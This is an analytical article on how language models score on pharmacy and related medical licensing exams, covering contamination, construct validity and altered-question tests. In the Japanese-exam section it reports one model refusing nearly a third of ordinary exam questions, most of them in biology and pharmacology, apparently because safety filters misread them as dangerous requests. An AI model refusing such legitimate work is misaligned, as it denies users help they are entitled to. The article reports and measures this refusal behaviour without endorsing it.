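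The selection and prediction problems are hard for a different reason. Chemists can rarely tell from a drawing alone how a compound will behave, so they run experiments. One problem concerns drugs that block PRMT5, a protein of interest in cancer research. The model had to predict how strongly three related compounds would block the protein inside cells, how easily they would cross cell barriers and how fast liver enzymes would break them down. In later experiments, which the problem withheld, compound 23 worked at a lower concentration, but compound 24 crossed the barriers more easily and lasted longer.

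If the total score is a weighted average of the four parts (structures, explanations, selection and prediction), selection and prediction together count for at most about 31% of it. If they counted for more, a model with about half marks on them could not reach 84.5% overall, even with perfect scores on the other two parts. The total therefore mostly reflects how well a model handles structures and explains evidence.

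The software company Vellum lists a much lower score for GPT-6 Astra, 49.3%, on an earlier, internal MedChemBench. That figure and the 83.3% in the November release are for the same model, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress.

MedChemBench makes it hard to argue that language models in general cannot handle molecular structures. The November pharmacy study found a weakness in medicinal chemistry, but its top scorer, ChatGPT-4o-mini, is much older than GPT-6.2 Astra. Pharmacy students mostly face questions about known drugs, such as which part of a molecule makes it resist an enzyme. These questions are closer to the structure and explanation parts of MedChemBench than to predicting an unpublished measurement. A current frontier model would therefore probably do much better on the study's medicinal chemistry questions than the November results suggest, although nobody has reported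 how one scores on them.

For drug research, the remaining weakness matters more. *Evaluating the Progression of Large Language Model Capabilities for Small-Molecule Drug Design* also reports that frontier models are increasingly proficient at chemistry tasks but have much room for improvement where experimental data are scarce. OpenAI cautions that the models may have seen the published sources in training, and that the results don't establish whether they can discover drugs. Each response was a single attempt without tools, so a model that could search the literature or run calculations might do better.

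### Clinical microbiology

There is much less evidence on microbiology. *Assessment of the efficacy of ChatGPT responses to bacterial species-specific questions* (Dinasha, Nissanka and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-3.5 in February 2024 and ChatGPT 4.1 mini in April 2025. It used 18 types of question about each of 15 bacterial species, each phrased at three levels of technical detail, for a total of 810 prompts per model. The models answered in their own words.

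The researchers listed the key terms they expected in each answer, counted how many appeared and converted the count to a score from 0 to 5. An answer with five of 12 expected terms, for example, received partial credit. Only answers that scored 5 counted as accurate. A microbiologist then checked the classifications.

| Rating | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT 4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 40.4% | 56.3% |
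| Mixed or incomplete | 58.1% | 43.2% |
| Inaccurate | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The 56.3% in the bacterial study and the 90% in the pharmacy study measure different things. A multiple-choice question gives full marks for picking the right antibiotic from four options, whereas the bacterial study counted a true answer as incomplete if it omitted some expected terms. ChatGPT 4.1 mini's answers were almost never rated entirely inaccurate, though a "mixed" answer could still contain errors.

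More technical wording led to better answers. ChatGPT 4.1 mini averaged 3.75 out of 5 on the vaguest prompts and 4.65 on the most precise ones. A question such as "how do you identify *Streptococcus*?" doesn't specify whether the person wants a simple description or a list of laboratory tests, and the list scored higher. Exam questions are usually precise, so students who copy them into a chatbot should get answers that score nearer the upper end of that range.

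Dinasha and colleagues tested no other subject, so their results can't show whether microbiology is harder for models than, say, therapeutics. The November study found that it was, and there are several possible reasons. Microbiology questions may include photographs of stained bacteria or tables of laboratory results. Some also depend on the drug concentration that separates "susceptible" from "resistant" strains, which standards bodies revise from time to time, so the answer key may be out of date. Researchers would have to examine the wrong answers to find out which of these mattered.

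### Whether the question type causes the errors

Yesil attributes the weaker results to failures in "complex clinical reasoning and visual data". But lower accuracy on one type of question doesn't show that what defines the type caused the errors. Medicinal chemistry questions, for example, often include drawings. Models that mainly misread drawings will score low on these questions even if they answer text-only chemistry questions very well.

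To see how this could happen, suppose a model takes an invented exam of 227 questions and gets 93% of the text-only questions and 75% of the image questions right, whatever the subject.

| Subject | Text only | With image | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 93% of 16 | 75% of 24 | 82% of 40 |
| Other subjects | 93% of 179 | 75% of 8 | 92% of 187 |
| Whole exam | 93% of 195 | 75% of 32 | 90% of 227 |

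The model scores ten points lower on medicinal chemistry, but only because 60% of the chemistry questions have images, compared with 4% of the others. Higher-order questions can show a similar gap if they more often include graphs or tables.

A regression can separate such effects by comparing questions that share the other features. For right and wrong answers, the usual form is logistic regression:

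log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × higher-order + *c* × image + *d* × chemistry + *e* × microbiology

Here *p* is the probability of a right answer, and each feature is 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. *c* describes the effect of an image among questions of the same level and subject. In the invented exam, an image cuts the odds of a right answer from about 13:1 to 3:1. The regression would attribute that entire effect to *c*, so *d* would be zero. An analysis of all five models would also have to account for the fact that they all answered the same questions.

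The regression can separate the effects of these features only if the exam combines them in enough different ways. If every chemistry question had a drawing and no other question did, no calculation could tell the two effects apart. The number of errors also limits how many features the regression can include. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten errors per feature, and ChatGPT-4o-mini made only 20, enough for two of the four features. Leaving out a relevant feature can also make the results misleading. For example, higher-order questions may more often have a debatable answer key, and disagreements with the key would then look like poor reasoning.

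An image-removal test gives more direct evidence because only the image changes. The model answers each image question with the picture, without it, and with an accurate text version, such as SMILES, in its place. If it still answers correctly without the picture, it didn't need the image. If it fails with the picture but succeeds with the text version, the likely problem is reading the image. If it fails with both, the problem is probably the chemistry or the reasoning. The text version must not give the answer away, as a description of question 3 would if it mentioned the extra group on Y's ring.

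Such a test needs more image questions than many exams contain. Suppose a model gets 24 of 32 image questions right and, when given text versions, corrects seven of its errors but makes one new one. Its accuracy rises from 75% to 94%, but the exact McNemar p-value is 0.07, just short of significance. Researchers could add image questions from other exams.

The critical care study already provides part of this test. Yang and colleagues converted all images to text before giving the models the questions, so misread images cannot explain GPT-4's 20-point gap between recall and application. For the five models in the November study, the separate effects of images, subject and question level remain unknown.

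## Pharmacy exam scores of older and newer models

OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, the model behind the top score in the November study, on 18 July 2024. The company called it "our most cost-efficient small model" in the launch announcement, *GPT‑4o mini* (2024). Developers paid 15 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and 60 cents per million it wrote. A million tokens fill roughly 2,500 book pages, so if each of the 227 exam questions and each answer took up half a page, the whole exam would cost about three cents. The model's knowledge ends in October 2023, so it would miss later changes to treatment guidelines unless someone supplied them.

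Students can no longer choose GPT-4o mini in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company replaced it there with GPT-4.1 mini on 14 May 2025, then withdrew that model too in February 2026. Developers can still use GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send questions to a model. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o mini from the API on 14 January 2027, and it recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement.

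### Product names and model versions

One product name can cover several versions of a model. OpenAI updated GPT-4o mini in ChatGPT on 5 November 2024 without changing its name. Developers can request a dated version, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, through the API. Two studies of "ChatGPT-4o-mini" may therefore have tested different versions. Readers can tell only if the researchers report when and how they accessed the model.

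The test date would also show how old the November results are. If the researchers used ChatGPT, they probably tested GPT-4o mini before mid-May 2025, almost 18 months before News-Medical reported the study. If they used the API, they could have tested it much later.

The 2025 study of five chatbots on infectious disease questions has a similar problem. Its top scorer was ChatGPT 3.5, but the researchers ran their tests in February and March 2025, after GPT-4o mini had replaced that model in ChatGPT in July 2024. They either accessed the old model some other way or tested a newer one under the old name.

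Even studies published quickly can describe models that already have successors. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models* tested ChatGPT 5.4 on 8 and 9 April 2026 and was published on 6 July, but ChatGPT was running GPT-5.5 by the end of May. A study that takes a year or more to appear can miss several generations of models.

### The same Japanese exam from 2023 to 2026

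The clearest evidence of progress comes from Japan, where one research team has given successive models the same 345 questions from the February 2022 national pharmacist licensing exam. The questions cover nine subjects, including physics, chemistry, pharmacology and pharmacy practice, and 61 contain diagrams. Each has five options, of which one or two are correct. To pass, candidates needed 62.9% overall and had to meet two further conditions. The average candidate scored 68.2%.

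Sato and Ogasawara (2024), in *ChatGPT (GPT-4) passed the Japanese National License Examination for Pharmacists in 2022*, found that GPT-4 passed and GPT-3.5 failed. A year later, Sato, Ogasawara and Sakurai, in *Performance Evaluation of 18 Generative AI Models (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity)*, compared 18 models available in 2024. A third study, *Near-Saturation Accuracy and Safety-Driven Refusals of Frontier Generative Artificial Intelligence Models*, added four models from June 2026. The table shows those four and some of the earlier ones.

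| Model | Tested | Right answers out of 345 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | November 2023 | 250 | 72.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | May 2024 | 134 | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 294 | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 215 | 62.3% |
| Perplexity Pro | December 2024 | 301 | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 334 | 96.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | June 2026 | 339 | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 342 | 99.1% |
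| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 241 | 69.9%, counting refusals as errors |

GPT-4o mini missed the overall pass mark by two questions. The researchers marked all 61 diagram questions wrong because the model could not accept pictures in ChatGPT at the time, although it could through the API. It scored 75.7% on the 284 text-only questions.

GPT-4o mini's results also varied widely by subject. It got 36 of 40 pharmacology questions right (90%), but only 7 of 20 in biology and 2 of 20 in chemistry. An infectious disease pharmacy exam probably resembles the pharmacology questions more than the physics or chemistry ones. The same model could therefore score 62% on the Japanese exam and 91% on the November one without having improved.

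The strongest models of 2024 had similar weaknesses. Sato and colleagues picked the best model from each of four services: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity. These four averaged 51% in chemistry and 76% in physics, but more than 80% in every other subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on diagram questions, answering 47 of 61 correctly. No model correctly answered more than 11 of the 19 questions with chemical structures.

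Sato and colleagues also compared these four with three models from earlier in the period, using a regression that accounted for the models answering the same questions. The newer models did significantly better, and diagram questions were significantly harder. But they found no evidence that the gap between text and diagram questions had narrowed (p = 0.53).

By June 2026 that gap had mostly closed on this exam. GPT-5.5 made only three errors in total, so it must have got at least 58 of the 61 diagram questions right. By the same reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash got at least 55 right and Claude Opus 4.8 at least 50, so all three beat the best result from 2024. The Japanese health ministry publishes the questions and answers, so some of the improvement may reflect memorisation. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since come out and had the top score on MedChemBench in November.

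### When a model refuses to answer

Claude Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic, scored lowest of the four newest models because it often declined to answer. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained no final answer choice. Fable 5 refused 101 of the 345 questions (29.3%), answered 241 correctly and got three wrong.

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Accuracy |
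|---|---|---|
| Counted as errors | 241 ÷ 345 | 69.9% |
| Left out | 241 ÷ 244 | 98.8% |

The first figure measures how useful the model was on the whole exam, and the second measures how often it was right when it answered. Neither predicts what it would have scored if it had answered everything, because the questions it refused may have been harder than the rest. Its accuracy would have stayed at 69.9% if it had got all 101 wrong, and it would have matched GPT-5.5's 342 correct answers if it had got them all right.

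Refusals depended heavily on the subject.

| Subject | Questions refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Pharmacology | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
| Pharmacy practice | 0 of 95 | 0% |
| The other six subjects combined | 54 of 190 | 28% |

The researchers suspect that safety software misclassified ordinary exam questions as requests about dangerous biological or chemical material. Questions about microbes, toxins and how drugs act can resemble such requests. The researchers had no access to the software, so they could not confirm this.

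Models could refuse many questions on an infectious disease exam for the same reason. Suppose a model refused 60 of the 227 questions in the November exam and got 165 of the other 167 right. It would score 72.7% if refusals counted as errors, far below GPT-4o mini's 91.2%, but 98.8% if they were left out. If the November researchers counted refusals as errors, none of their five models can have refused much more than a tenth of the questions.

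### Chinese licensing exams

ChatGPT has scored lower on Chinese exams than some Chinese models. *Assessing LLMs' Performance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 2,306 text-only questions from the pharmacist licensing exams of 2017 to 2021. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered 90.0% correctly, and ChatGPT-4o answered 76.1% correctly.

The gap was widest in basic pharmaceutical science. On the 2017 questions in that subject, DeepSeek-R1 got 106 of 120 right and ChatGPT-4o got 60. On dispensing and reviewing prescriptions, the two models differed significantly in only one of the five years. Wang and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's lead to training on more Chinese medical and pharmaceutical text, but did not test this explanation.

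Newer models showed a similar pattern in the July 2026 study, which used the 480 questions of the 2024 exam. Kimi 2.6 scored 89.6%, Doubao 2.0 89.0%, DeepSeek V3.2 87.3%, Qwen 3.5 77.9% and ChatGPT 5.4 72.5%. The first three did not differ significantly from one another, but each scored significantly higher than Qwen and ChatGPT.

The five models averaged 89.5% on drug treatment, the subject that includes medicines for infections, and 76.5% on drug law. Among question types, they scored lowest on questions with several correct answers, averaging 69%, where an incomplete selection earned no credit. They averaged 90% on case-based questions, but there were only 40 of those.

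ChatGPT 5.4 scored lower in this study than the much older ChatGPT-4o did in the earlier one. The questions and instructions were different, so this does not show that ChatGPT got worse. The July researchers told the models to give only the letters of their answers, which may have hurt models that benefit from writing out their reasoning. They also used each website's default settings. OpenAI was offering both a fast model, GPT-5.3 Instant, and the slower GPT-5.4 Thinking around that time, so the choice of setting may have affected the result.

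### American practice questions and outside drug data

*DrugRAG* (Kazemzadeh, Mokhtari Dizaji et al., 2025) tested eleven models on 141 practice questions for the North American pharmacist licensing exam. GPT-5 scored highest, at 92%. OpenAI's o3 (89%), Claude Opus 4.5 (87%) and the specialised medical model Medical Chat (85%) did not differ significantly from GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 81%. Two small models, each with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), scored lowest, at 46% each.

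The researchers then tested whether information from outside a model could improve its answers. Their method has three steps:

1. The o3 model reads the question and picks out three to six key terms.
2. Medical Chat uses these terms to retrieve up to 200 words of drug information, such as a drug's uses, dose limits and contraindications (reasons not to give it).
3. The model under test receives the question together with this information and chooses an answer.

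All five models that the researchers tested with this method improved.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with drug data | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 67% | 21 |
| Bio-Medical Llama 3 8B | 46% | 59% | 13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 71% | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 79% | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 84% | 9 |

Part of the gain may have come from o3 and Medical Chat rather than from the drug data. Both scored higher on these questions than any of the five models did alone, and Medical Chat could have effectively supplied the answer. None of the five scored above Medical Chat's own 85%, even with its help. Kazemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that using Medical Chat as both a test subject and a source of information may make the results circular.

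They also did not try the method on any model that scored above 75% without outside data. Their results therefore show little about how much such data would help a model that already scores about 90%, like those in the November study. That model would have fewer gaps in its knowledge, though current drug information could still help with questions about guidelines that changed after its training.

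### Results across 41 studies

A score of about 90% is normal for a model of GPT-4o mini's generation. In *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions*, Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues (2026) combined 207 scores from 41 studies of biomedical questions. Six of the studies covered pharmacology, and five covered microbiology and immunology. The researchers included only questions in English and concentrated on those without images. They used each model's first attempt and left out models given extra training for the test.

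| OpenAI models | Combined accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 59.3% | 54.2% to 64.3% |
| GPT-4 | 81.9% | 78.4% to 85.0% |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 90.1% | 88.0% to 91.9% |

Model version explained more than half of the variation in OpenAI models' scores. No other feature the researchers examined, such as where the questions came from or whether they described a patient, explained more than 3%. This fits the Japanese results, in which newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company.

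The probability of a right answer rose from 59% in the oldest group of models to 90% in the newest, so the newest models were about one and a half times as likely to answer correctly. Cheverko and colleagues describe them as more than six times as likely, but their figure of 6.36 is an odds ratio. It compares the number of right answers for each wrong one, which rose from about 1.5 to 9.

### Score ceilings

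The Japanese exam has reached its ceiling for the best models, meaning that their scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between them. GPT-5.5 made three errors, so even a future model with a perfect score would beat it by only three questions, which is too few to be statistically significant.

It might still show that a model is worse. Claude Opus 4.8 got eight fewer questions right than GPT-5.5. The exact McNemar p-value for that difference is between 0.008 and 0.06, depending on how many errors the two models shared.

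Percentages also make progress look small when scores are near 100%. The best Japanese score rose only 12 points from Perplexity Pro in 2024 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, but the number of errors fell from 44 to three.

GPT-4o mini missed 20 questions on the November exam, so a better model could answer up to 20 more correctly, or somewhat fewer if the answer key contains errors.

### Why the scores do not form one ranking

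GPT-4o scored 85% on the Japanese exam, 81% on the American practice questions and 76% on the Chinese exams, so it would appear three times in a single ranking of all these results. That ranking would also place ChatGPT 5.4, which scored 72.5% on the Chinese exam, below GPT-4o mini, which is nearly two years older but scored 91.2% on the November exam.

The exams differ in several ways that affect the scores. Blind guessing succeeds 25% of the time on a question with four choices and one right answer, but only 10% of the time on a question that requires picking the two right answers out of five. The Chinese studies used only text questions, while about a sixth of the Japanese questions had diagrams. Licensing exams also test national drug law, which has little to do with treating infections.

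Sato and colleagues note that models tend to do worse in languages with less training text, and suggest that the Japanese scores might have been higher with English translations. An older exam may have an outdated answer key. Researchers also use different prompts and settings, as the Chinese results show.

A fair comparison would give GPT-4o mini and newer models the same 227 questions with the same prompt, and report refusals separately. Judging from the Japanese results, a current frontier model would probably score higher than 91.2% if it answered every question. Researchers have only a few weeks left to run this comparison, because most developers will lose access to GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027.

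## Whether an exam score shows that a model is competent

A pharmacist who scored 91.2% on an exam about infections would probably know how to treat many of them. It is tempting to conclude the same about a model with that score, and the argument is short:

1. A high score on this exam is good evidence that a human candidate is competent.
2. The model has a high score on this exam.
3. Therefore, there is good evidence that the model is competent.

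Besides the two premises, the conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that exam scores correlate with untested abilities in models as they do in people. That assumption can be wrong. For example, a person who can multiply two six-digit numbers in their head can almost certainly check a restaurant bill, but a pocket calculator can't read the bill even though it multiplies faster.

Even for people, a high exam score is only limited evidence of competence. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) point out that the American medical licensing exam tests the baseline knowledge a doctor needs before practising. Examiners refined it over decades by observing how people perform, and Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that it works the same way for models. New pharmacists also complete supervised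 practice, so nobody has to judge them on the exam alone.

### Why a short exam can test a person

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, state the hidden premise formally. Take a concept such as methicillin resistance and a long list of statements and treatment choices that may or may not fit it. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that marks each item *x* on the list as right (1) or wrong (0), and *f*₀ is the correct interpretation. *H* is the set of interpretations that people might hold, including the mistaken ones. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of test items for which

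if *f* is in *H* and *f*(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*₀.

*S* is a set of questions that no person can answer entirely correctly while misunderstanding the concept being tested. It can be short because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. The same questions are a valid test for models if models' possible interpretations are the same as people's. If models can misunderstand the concept in other ways, a model might answer every question in *S* correctly and still be wrong about the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the same name.

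For example, a model might explain that methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* also resists most related antibiotics, then choose cefazolin, one of those antibiotics, for a patient with such a strain. A student who could explain the resistance would be very unlikely to make that choice.

The researchers looked for this pattern in seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after a correct definition, they failed about 40% of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example of the concept. They also misjudged whether a given example fitted the concept about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. None of the concepts was medical, so these rates don't carry over to pharmacy, but they show that a model can define a concept correctly and still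 use it poorly.

The framework still supports the narrower conclusion that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another random sample from the same source, whatever its understanding is like.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score measures what people take it to measure. A construct is a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as depression or competence at treating infections. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the term "construct validity" in 1955.

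Alaa and colleagues describe several ways to gather evidence that an exam is valid. One is to check whether its questions reflect the work being tested. An infectious disease exam with ten questions on rare fungi and none on urinary infections would represent a pharmacist's work badly, and a comparison with hospital records could reveal the imbalance. Another is to check whether scores predict performance in practice, by testing whether models that score higher on exam cases also do better on similar real patients. When Alaa and colleagues checked popular medical tests for models against clinical data, they found significant gaps.

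Such checks can uncover two kinds of fault that the psychologist Samuel Messick distinguished. A test may measure too little of the ability, as when a pharmacy exam never requires the candidate to notice that a patient's allergy record is missing. Scores may also depend on something irrelevant, as when exam writers tend to make the right option the longest.

### The four Spanish exams

*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human candidates, question by question, on the January 2026 exams for entry to specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Each question has four options. A right answer earns three points and a wrong one loses one, so blind guessing gains nothing on average.

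The researchers tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku). They ran each of these six setups once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt that cast it as an expert, for a total of 12 configurations. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort with the neutral prompt scored highest overall, answering 795 of 839 questions correctly (94.8%).

| Exam | Questions | Best configuration | Average candidate | Correlation in difficulty |
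|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 203 | 99.5% | 67.7% | 0.30 |
| Nursing | 220 | 90.9% | 61.7% | 0.38 |
| Psychology | 210 | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.49 |
| Pharmacy | 206 | 98.1% | 65.6% | 0.38 |

The candidates' figures leave out the questions they skipped. If skipped questions count against them, the pharmacy average falls to 61.3%.

The last column compares which questions people and models find hard. For each question, the researchers calculated the share of candidates who got it right and the share of the 12 configurations that did. They then ranked the questions by each share and measured how well the two rankings agreed, using Spearman's correlation. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. Without ties, the formula for *n* questions is

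ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Here is an invented example with five questions, where rank 1 is the hardest.

| Question | Rank for people | Rank for models | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72 ÷ 120 = 0.40. The two rankings agree except that the question people find hardest is fairly easy for the models.

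The correlation across the four real exams was also 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.45. It was calculated from 828 questions, after excluding 11 with incomplete data. Questions that are harder for people therefore tend to be harder for models, but there are many exceptions.

Part of the mismatch comes from the models' high scores. All 12 configurations correctly answered the same 668 of the 828 questions, so the models' results cannot rank those questions by difficulty. García-Hidalgo and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations to test whether this explained the whole mismatch. They assumed that questions have the same order of difficulty for people and models, and that the models' advantage multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question. With a factor of 20, for instance, a model would have an 83% chance of correctly answering a question that 20% of people get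 right, and a 95% chance on one that 50% get right.

Under that assumption, the correlation should have been about 0.63, and no simulation gave a value as low as 0.40. The simulations also predicted that all 12 configurations would correctly answer about 51 of the questions that fewer than half of the candidates got right, but the actual number was 147. The models therefore differ from the usual candidates in more than ability, at least as this simulation represents those candidates. A more complicated statistical model with a single scale of difficulty might still fit the data.

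Other results look more reassuring for the models. Whenever at least 80% of candidates answered a question correctly, at least half of the configurations did too, although the simulations also predicted this. When a configuration was wrong, it picked the candidates' most popular wrong option 64% of the time, compared with the 65% expected if it had spread its errors over the wrong options as people do. The models' stated confidence was also informative. A randomly chosen right answer from GPT-5.2 had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about nine times out of ten.

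The pharmacy exam may test little beyond memory. A Claude model classified GPT-5.2's explanations for 59 of its correct pharmacy answers, 44 as factual recall and 12 as clinical reasoning. In medicine, it classified 37 of 60 explanations as clinical reasoning. No clinician checked these labels, and an explanation may not reflect how GPT-5.2 reached its answer.

### Long answers and missing pictures

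Exam writers often add qualifications to the right option to make it strictly correct, which makes it longer. Always choosing the longest option would have scored 34.6% on the Spanish exams, compared with 25% for blind guessing. García-Hidalgo and colleagues also trained a simple program on 11 surface features, including length, position and words such as "always". It scored 34.4%, so the other features did not improve on using length alone.

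The models were right on 93.2% of the questions that this program could solve and 91.7% of those it could not. After the researchers adjusted for how hard each question was for people, the models did no better on the solvable questions, and possibly slightly worse (odds ratio 0.87, 95% interval 0.72 to 1.04). These cues therefore probably don't explain the high scores. The models may use subtler cues, since earlier researchers found that models could beat chance when given only the answer options, without the question.

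The image questions reveal a different problem. In medicine, the researchers supplied the pictures. In nursing and pharmacy, they sent only the text.

| Exams | Pictures | Accuracy on image questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Supplied | 89.9% | 96.6% |
| Nursing and pharmacy | Withheld | 71.2% | 95.1% |

The two rows come from different exams with 24 image questions each, so the difference between 89.9% and 71.2% does not measure how much the pictures helped. But 71.2% is far above chance for questions whose pictures the models never saw. The best pharmacy configuration made only four errors, so it got at least 10 of the 14 image questions right without the images. A teacher who saw those marks would wrongly conclude that the model could read the pictures. In many cases the text probably gave away enough to answer the question, which can help human candidates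 too.

### Contamination

A model can also score well because its training data contained the exam questions or their answers, which is called contamination. Learning from a textbook that penicillin blocks cell-wall enzymes is ordinary study. But if a model has learned that the answer to question 14 is (c), its correct answer isn't evidence of how it would handle a new question.

If a model has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the questions and answers a share *a* of the rest correctly, its score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would need to have memorised half the exam to score 90%, or about 114 of the 227 questions on the November exam. Memorising that many is possible if the questions came from a public question bank, but unlikely if teachers wrote them for the study.

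Questions that teachers write for their own exams, like those Ros-Arlanzón and colleagues used, are less likely to be in a model's training data if they stay unpublished, because training data come largely from published text. They can still end up there, since teachers reuse questions from books, students post exams online, and a company may train on questions that users have typed into its chatbot. A question written after October 2023 cannot be in GPT-4o mini's original training data, though an older one that closely resembles it may be.

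The best models can probably score above 90% without having seen the questions. The models in García-Hidalgo and colleagues' study came out before the January 2026 exams, so they are unlikely to have trained on those exact questions. But the researchers do not rule out contamination, because exams can repeat earlier questions and topics, and the researchers did not test for it.

One way to check whether leaked questions have raised a model's score is to test it on new ones. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents MedEvalArena, a medical test whose questions can be regenerated, so a fresh set can replace one that has leaked.

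Another way to test for memorisation is to change a detail in the question so that the right answer changes. In the earlier cefepime question, a patient with a creatinine of 2.8 mg/dL needed 2 g once a day. If the creatinine is 0.9 instead, the kidney formula gives about 78 millilitres per minute and the right dose is the full 2 g every 8 hours. A model that has memorised the old answer instead of doing the calculation will now get the question wrong.

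A model may also score lower on altered questions because they are harder. Researchers can check this by making the same kind of change to questions the model has certainly never seen. If accuracy falls equally on both sets, the change probably made the questions harder, but if it falls mainly on the old questions, the model probably remembered some of them.

### Removing the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a public set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) describes one of the questions, about a newborn with an inward-turning foot. The original answer was "Reassurance",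 because the condition usually resolves on its own.

In March and April 2025, the researchers gave six models both versions of the 68 questions and asked them to reason step by step. All six did worse on the altered version. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which both work through a problem at length before answering, fell from 63 right answers to 57 and from 65 to 54, respectively. Llama 3.3 fell furthest, from 55 to 29, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each got 18 to 25 fewer right.

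Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would have done equally well on both versions, since the medicine was the same. They take the drop as a sign that models match familiar patterns. But the altered questions require a model to rule out all three remaining options, while the originals only require it to identify the best option. If it correctly rejects each of the three 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will reject all three only 73% of the time. People might also do worse on the altered questions, but no human candidates took them for comparison.

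The drop is weak evidence of memorisation. Having memorised "Reassurance" as the answer should make a model more likely to choose "None of the other answers" when "Reassurance" is missing. The results fit better with a tendency to pick whichever medical option looks most plausible. That tendency works on ordinary exams, where one of the options is nearly always right. It could do harm in a pharmacy, where the best response to a prescription may be that none of the drugs under consideration is suitable.

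Bedi told Dolan that a set of 68 questions from one exam "isn't the full picture of AI capabilities" and that other ways of testing reasoning might give different results.

A milder change had less effect on the better models. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models MedQA questions with the usual instruction that only one option is correct, and then told them that more than one could be. The median score fell from 86% to 80%, but 14 of the 16 still passed the 60% mark, and o3, o4-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 stayed above 90%. Llama-4-Scout, MedGemma and Gemma-3 lost more than 35%. A model may add a second answer because it is following the misleading instruction, so part of this loss could have a cause other than missing medical knowledge. When the researchers used software agents to repeatedly rework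 the questions to provoke errors, most models missed most of the questions they had first answered correctly.

### Which objections survive

The six models that Bedi and colleagues tested and the seven that Mancoridis and colleagues tested are all several generations old, and DeepSeek-R1's smaller drop suggests that better reasoning helps. The fall from 55 to 29 therefore can't be assumed to hold for current frontier models. But the age of the models does little to defend the November study's result, because GPT-4o mini is older than most of the models that Bedi and colleagues tested. Its 91.2% could well fall on altered questions. The difference between what is hard for people and what is hard for models also appeared in GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, which are much newer, though not the latest.

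Human candidates also benefit from cues and from exposure to old exams. In the Spanish exams, candidates averaged 66% on questions that the surface-feature program could solve and 61% on the rest. Those questions may also have been easier for other reasons, but the gap is at least as large as the gap for the models. Many students prepare with past papers, which resembles contamination on a small scale. Cues and familiar questions are therefore weak grounds for dismissing a model's score while accepting a student's. However, a model may have seen far more published questions in its training data than any student could read.

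A high score also rules out gross ignorance of the tested material, unless contamination was extensive. A candidate who knew half the answers and guessed blindly on the rest would expect about 142 right out of 227 and would almost never reach 207. GPT-4o mini evidently has a lot of information about antibiotics and bacteria, and it can usually pick out the relevant piece when the right answer is among the choices. This makes it somewhat useful to a student who wants to look up which drugs act against *Pseudomonas*.

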